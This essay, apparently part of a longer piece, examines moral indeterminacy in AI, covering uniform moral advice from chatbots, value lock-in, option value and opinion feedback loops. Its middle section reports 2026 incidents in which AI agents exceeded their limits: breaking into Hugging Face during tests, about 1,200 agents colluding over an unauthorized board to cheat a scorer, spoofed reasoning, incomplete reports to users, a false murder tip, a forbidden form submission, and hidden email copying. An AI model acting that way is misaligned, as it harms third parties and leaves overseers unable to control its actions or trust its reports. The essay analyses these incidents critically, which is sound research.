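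| Answers compared | Average agreement | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from the same model | Over 91% | 59% |
| One from each of 10 models | Over 83% | 62% |

Each model usually gave the same advice every time, and models from different developers usually agreed with each other, so a person who dislikes one assistant's advice is unlikely to get different advice from another. These results are good evidence that AI systems apply their tie-breakers consistently and at scale. They also suggest that the tie-breaker is often something the models share, such as similar training data.

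These results have two limitations. First, ten people are a small sample. If 70% of a population preferred one action, a group of ten would still split evenly about 10% of the time, compared with 25% if the population were evenly divided. So in some of the apparent ties, most people may prefer one action, and the models may have picked up that preference. Second, the researchers told the models to commit to one action, because models often hedge on dilemmas, so the results apply to users who insist on a clear recommendation. Taubenfeld and colleagues leave open how models should behave in these cases, and they don't claim that models should copy the spread of human opinion.

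The models might also agree because one action is better and half the people missed it. This is less convincing because even on easier questions, where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some of the most advanced models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of scenarios. For example, models tended to encourage people to express their emotions when most of the human raters favored composure. A shared bias of this kind would also make the models agree on questions that divide people.

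A similar pattern appears in research on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asks who a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto found in 2024 that larger models' preferences were close to the average human's but much more extreme, so a modest human leaning became an almost fixed rule.

Models are alike in their reasons as well as their verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that people and models chose for their judgments. The most advanced models agreed with each other more than the human annotators did, and much more than the models agreed with the humans. A lie can be wrong both because it is dishonest and because it breaks a promise, so people and models can give different reasons without either being mistaken. But if they condemn the same lie for different reasons,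 they may disagree about an unfamiliar case in which only one of those reasons applies, as in Alexander's happiness example.

Part of the narrowness may come from offering only two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to two-answer dilemmas. Models agreed with people much more when people chose one of the new options than when people chose an original one, mainly because both often chose the compromise. This supports the reply that many outcomes are acceptable, at least when a compromise exists. Tests with two options may therefore exaggerate how often a model has to take sides.

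Users could try to get more variety by asking a model to speak for a particular group, but this worked poorly in two studies from 2025. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, models portrayed different countries' values as very similar and near the middle of the scale. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a given country, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. With a better prompt, it was still about twice as large as the gap between countries.

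None of these studies shows what a model would do with the power to act on its preferences. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their own values predicted their advice poorly. Many models endorsed thinking before acting, for instance, but then recommended something impulsive. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) similarly found that some models justified their choices with sophisticated moral arguments but chose actions that fit simpler ones. Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. This is mildly reassuring, but a stated preference about power is weak evidence of how an agent will behave during a difficult task.

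### Agents that exceeded their limits

Incidents in 2026 provide more direct evidence, although most occurred during testing and some involved unreleased models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

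The research organizations METR and Redwood Research drew on six days of work at OpenAI for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

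noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of their motives. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes a similar explanation from OpenAI, that the agents' actions were an unintended result of trying to solve the evaluation.

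This is a clear case of a proxy failing. OpenAI used a test score as a stand-in for cybersecurity skill, but the agents pursued the score in ways that didn't reflect that skill, and harmed another company. One of the investigators also discussed the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Under a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that the agents were perhaps just trying very hard to complete the task, since hiding information and influencing the evaluator can help with that. If so, this was a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

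OpenAI found related problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was also less likely than before to give up on hard tasks. Greater persistence may have made it more likely to overstep, but persistence and overstepping don't always go together. OpenAI had reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its scope.

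Other developers' models have behaved in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police and had submitted a federal form after being told not to submit it. The agent that submitted the form was disobeying its instructions rather than filling a gap in them.

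Instructions can also be part of the problem. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment in which agents, apparently running on a Google model, were given an impossible task and repeatedly told never to stop. They then overstepped their limits.

In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them, the Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI suspects the behavior came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, training for one purpose produced an unintended and harmful tendency. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether misbehavior like this can be traced to specific training runs.

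### Whether human values left these cases open

The argument that indeterminacy makes catastrophe more likely begins with the claim that where human values don't settle what an AI should do, something else does. In these incidents, human values did settle what the agents should do, though their instructions may not have covered it. Hardly anyone thinks that an AI should break into a company's systems to do better on a test, or give the police a false tip about a murder.

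How much initiative an agent should take is a harder question. An agent that asks permission at every step is tiresome, but one that rarely asks will sometimes do things its user didn't want. Suppose we use made-up numbers to score three ways of working on how much the agent gets done and how well it respects other people's wishes and property. The admissible weights on getting things done run from 0.4 to 0.6.

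| Way of working | Gets things done | Respects others | Value at a weight of 0.4 | Value at a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks often | 3 | 10 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Asks only when it seems important | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Breaks in when it gets stuck | 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

It is unsettled whether the agent should ask often or only occasionally, but breaking in is worse than either at every admissible weight. Jain describes safety as involving a trade-off, and people's values may well not fully determine how to make it. But the reported incidents are in the bottom row. Failing to tell a user accurately what it has done is also a mistake on any reasonable view of how independent an agent should be.

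The incidents are therefore evidence of ordinary misalignment. They show that a proxy or a drive to finish a task can lead agents to do determinately wrong things, and that many agents can do so together. They would have been just as bad if human values ranked every possible outcome, so they don't show that indeterminacy causes harm. They don't support the dissolving argument either, because it applies only where human values are indeterminate.

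These incidents do make one part of the worsening argument more plausible. A model may have a firm preference on a question that divides people, and an agent may break rules to complete a task. An agent with both traits could break rules to impose its answer, and cause determinate harm over a question with no correct answer. But the explanations so far involve test scores, unfinished tasks and side effects of training, not an agent's view on a disputed moral question.

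Researchers could test for this combination by giving agents a harmless simulated task that includes a choice on which people are divided. The agent could get its preferred option only by exceeding its permissions. In a second version, the agent would have no preference between the options. If agents overstepped more often in the first version, their preferences on unsettled questions would be giving them a reason to break rules. If they overstepped equally often in both, the cause would more likely be a general determination to finish the task.

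Companies are trying to fill the gaps in agents' instructions. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says agents optimize for completing a task and don't reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks now restrict what their internal agents can access and how long they can keep working. The banks can write these rules because they know what they want to prevent, but when people's values don't settle a question, whoever writes the rule has to choose an answer.

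## Settling open moral questions too early

If a bank gives its AI agents a bad rule, it can change the rule next week. But a much more powerful system might answer an open moral question in a way that nobody could change later. That may be a serious loss even if the answer isn't determinately wrong and never leads to a disaster, as with a Stewardship constitution that nobody can amend.

### How an AI could make an answer permanent

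Rulers who tried to fix their values for good have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list the usual reasons: foreign armies invade, leaders die and their successors hold different values, inventions such as the printing press help spread new beliefs, and soldiers or officials turn against the government. The three researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove nearly all of these causes.

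To last, an institution would need an exact record of its values. A written text can't provide this, because the people who wrote it never considered most of the cases that come up later. With AGI, the institution could store an artificial mind that had studied the values in detail, and consult it about each new case. Extra copies would protect against damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that most of them are faulty is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

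The institution would also need loyal staff. It could replace soldiers and officials with AIs, test them in simulations, and regularly check them against the original version. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares these checks to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If the institution dominated the world militarily, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

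A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. If each step had a 5% chance of failure, the government would have about a 70% chance of getting through seven steps, or 1,270 years. If the chance of failure began at 5% and halved with each step, the government would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

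Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure about the storage and the defense, but less sure that an AI's values would stay fixed as it learned. They argue that lock-in would be feasible, but say little about how likely it is. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it and it still decays.

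If such an institution's values were indeterminate, they wouldn't settle what it should do in some new cases. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could keep its AIs away from troublesome questions, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress so that the questions never arose. Alternatively, the stored mind could answer the questions, but its answers would depend partly on training artifacts, which error correction would preserve as faithfully as the values. A majority vote among copies wouldn't help, since they would all have the same artifacts.

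### What waiting is worth

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord think humanity should take its time over permanent decisions. Ord's book *The Precipice*, which Hanson quotes at length in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, divides the future into three phases. Humanity first makes the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes low and keeps it low. It then works out what it really wants, and only then acts on the answer. Ord calls the middle phase the *Long Reflection*. Proposals for its length range from centuries to millions of years.

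Environmental economists had already studied when it is better to wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness. People can preserve it now and still build on it later, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back if they discover that it was worth more. Economists call the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible step its *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

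Suppose a society must choose between two constitutions, and either choice is permanent. After more thought, it is equally likely to favor either one. The one it would come to favor is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.2. Then:

value of choosing now = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

If the society waits, it gets the right constitution, which is worth 1, minus whatever it loses by waiting. So waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.4.

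The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the society is already 90% sure which constitution it will favor, choosing now is worth 0.92, so waiting is better only if the delay reduces value by less than 0.08. If reflection finds the right answer only three times in four, that limit is 0.2. If the wrong constitution is worth 0.9 instead of 0.2, the limit is 0.05. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that few futures come close to the best. If that is true, it is a reason to expect wrong answers to often be worth much less than 0.9.

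The main drawback of waiting may be risk. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and each year of waiting carries a small chance of it that a permanent settlement would have removed. Over 1,000 years, a risk of 0.01% a year leaves waiting worth about 0.90, still much better than the 0.6 from settling now. A risk of 0.1% a year reduces it to 0.37. Waiting and settling are equally good at a risk of about 0.05% a year. This is a good reason to deal with the largest risks before starting to reflect, as Ord proposes.

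Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Moral questions may be different, because people might find out what they think of Self-Rule only by living under it. They would then learn more from a trial they can end than from waiting.

### When there is nothing to learn

The calculation assumes that the society will eventually favor one of the constitutions. Suppose instead that it never will, because one admissible value function gives Stewardship 1 and Self-Rule 0.2, and another gives the reverse. If the society adopts Stewardship now, the result scores 1 on the first function and 0.2 on the second. If waiting lowers each score by 0.1 and the society then adopts Stewardship anyway, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Waiting is determinately worse than making the same choice at once, so the option-value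 argument fails for questions that will never have an answer.

People usually can't tell in advance whether reflection will settle a moral question. If there is a 25% chance that it will, the expected gain from waiting is a quarter of 0.4, or 0.1. Waiting could still be worthwhile, but only if the losses from delay are smaller than that.

Deciding what to do is harder if reflection produces a verdict by changing people's values rather than by discovering something. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives option value from uncertainty about future preferences. On that approach, if later generations might love a wilderness, we have a reason to keep it for them, whatever makes them love it. But that reason seems weaker if they could just as easily come to love shopping centers instead, depending on what we do while we wait.

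In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to make permanent decisions now, and that correcting these flaws will take a very long time. In a discussion of the piece, one commenter compared reflection to factoring an enormous number, where even the best method might miss a factor, so its output could differ from the true answer. Another replied that a number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses, but if values come from people, the output of their reflection may be the goal itself. On that view, people could still reach a later verdict even though their reflection had nothing to get right. The verdict would matter because it was their own, which is a claim about who should decide.

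### People's claim to decide

In the constitution example, suppose the power to amend the constitution is part of self-government, and losing it lowers Stewardship's score for self-government from 3 to 2.5. Stewardship's overall value then falls from 4.6 to 4.3 if welfare has a weight of 0.4, and from 5.4 to 5.2 if welfare has a weight of 0.6. Permanent Stewardship is therefore determinately worse than Stewardship that people can amend, although neither version is determinately better or worse than Self-Rule.

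Losing the power to amend seems to be the best explanation of how making an acceptable answer permanent can be a real loss. This explanation assumes that people's values settle that the power to amend matters, but it doesn't require a correct constitution or a later verdict. Some people might disagree that this power matters. After a civil war, for example, many would be glad of a settlement that nobody could reopen.

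If people's claim to decide is what matters, they have no reason to put off choosing. The society could vote for Stewardship today, provided it could vote again later. The claim also counts against permanent decisions made by people, because a generation that fixed the constitution forever would deny that choice to everyone born later. So a committee of thoughtful humans is not much better than an AI if nobody can revise the committee's decisions.

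### Values that lasted and values that changed

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* uses Confucianism to illustrate how long values can last once they win. According to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, Confucianism was a fairly obscure school of thought until it rose under China's Han dynasty, and then stayed influential for over a thousand years. MacAskill compares the earlier period of competing schools to molten glass that could still take many shapes, and thinks our own age is similar. The reviewer in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) complains that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable an age is and little evidence that ours is unusually so.

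Rulers have also tried to destroy rival values by force, with mixed results. MacAskill describes how Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she could not control what her successor believed, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

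An AI that never died would remove the problem of succession, but that may matter less than it seems. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that without aging, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. Outsiders can also undo a settlement. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

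MacAskill also asks whether the abolition of slavery could easily not have happened. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says this question leads him to focus on the parts of the history that seem unexpected. That is a sensible way to look for turning points, but it probably makes the past look more changeable than it was.

These cases are good evidence that people with power will try to make their values last. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could succeed for more than a few centuries, because no ruler has yet had the technology the argument depends on.

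### Feedback between people and chatbots

Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies what happens when a language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to people, and then learns from the people it has influenced. Users treat the model as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own views.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate a number. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Every round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

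(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, old opinions build up faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes confident in a wrong number. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the result is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so early errors fade. With both weights at 0.11, it is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and after 20 round trips the earliest evidence has about 45 times its original weight. People may put less trust in an AI's summary as the group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically push the result above 1.

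In this model, there is a true number that the group can get wrong. If people were instead discussing a moral question with no correct answer, the feedback loop would presumably still make them certain, and chance variations in their early opinions would determine which answer they became certain of.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model played an expert who summarized everyone's opinions for the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale, which ran from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Because the simulated people followed instructions about how far to trust the expert and received no new evidence,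 the simulation shows how disagreement could disappear but doesn't establish that this happens among real people.

The researchers also analyzed 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and looked for sudden changes when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three replacements they could study.

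Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two were statistically significant, neither of them the main measure. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. People can also mention fewer concepts without changing their opinions, and developers have long since replaced these models.

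Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2026 that chatbots gave uniform advice. This makes the feedback loop more plausible, because users may hear a narrower range of moral views from chatbots than from each other. But the study didn't test whether users adopted the advice.

### Delay settles things too

Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that a long reflection would not keep all options open, because ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks that preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government, and that people would get used to a static world of moral discussion, which many would come to think ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken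 people's ability to reason and make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

Ord replies to Hanson, in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that neither he nor MacAskill proposed stopping all change. He wants to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people can be sure the risk is low or unavoidable. Meanwhile, philosophy, politics and civil society would continue in their usual messy way. He would ideally allow thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could take at most millions before losing an appreciable share of its future.

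This avoids freezing society, but somebody still has to stop everyone else from taking the radical steps. MacAskill calls this difficulty the "lock-in paradox" because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to stop everyone else could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Neither has shown which danger is greater, and the answer probably depends on how many actions the central power has to prevent.

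### Reflection without a single endpoint

Even with unlimited time, people might not all reach the same answer. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that someone who plans to learn many facts before deciding has to learn them in some order, and that each fact affects how she understands the next. Slightly different versions of the same plan could lead to vehement disagreement, in which case whoever chooses the plan would partly choose the answer.

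Nate Soares has urged AI developers not to lock in their own moral opinions, or those of any company, government or nation. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in theirs. One critic replied that there is no neutral way to avoid this, because every procedure for letting values develop favors some morals over others, and people can judge procedures only by preferences they already have.

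A defender of Soares answered that Soares was only asking for a procedure that doesn't favor the developers over everyone else, not one free of human values. The defender also expected few arbitrary choices on high-stakes questions. After reflection, people would largely agree about slavery, and those who disagreed about chocolate and vanilla ice cream could each have their favorite.

Constitutions are a harder case than either, because the stakes are high and members of one society can't each live under a different one. But the critic and the defender disagreed less than it seemed. The critic thought that many procedures for working out people's values might be about equally good, just as a favorite beef stew and a 30-course meal can be. Others would be clearly bad, such as exposing people to extreme stimuli and treating their reactions as their real values. Running several good procedures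 separately would help show which questions have a settled answer. If they all led to the conclusion that slavery is wrong but gave different answers about constitutions, people could act on the conclusion about slavery and keep the question of constitutions open.

### Answers worth keeping

Almost nobody wants future generations to be free to bring back slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might also want to permanently guarantee some basic human rights, or permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilization. If people are 99.9% sure of an answer, and the other numbers in the option-value calculation stay the same, waiting gains them at most 0.0008.

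However, confidence alone is a poor guide, because many Romans were presumably just as sure that slavery was acceptable. It seems more useful to ask whether a permanent answer leaves people able to correct their other answers. A ban on slavery protects people's ability to take part in later decisions, whereas permanent Stewardship takes some of that ability away. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as writing that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, though removing the risk of lock-in would be better.

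Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. To work as intended, it would have to keep the voting and reflection independent of the AIs that enforce its rules. If most citizens got their moral advice from one model, that advice could keep them from ever wanting to amend the constitution, even if they were free to do so.
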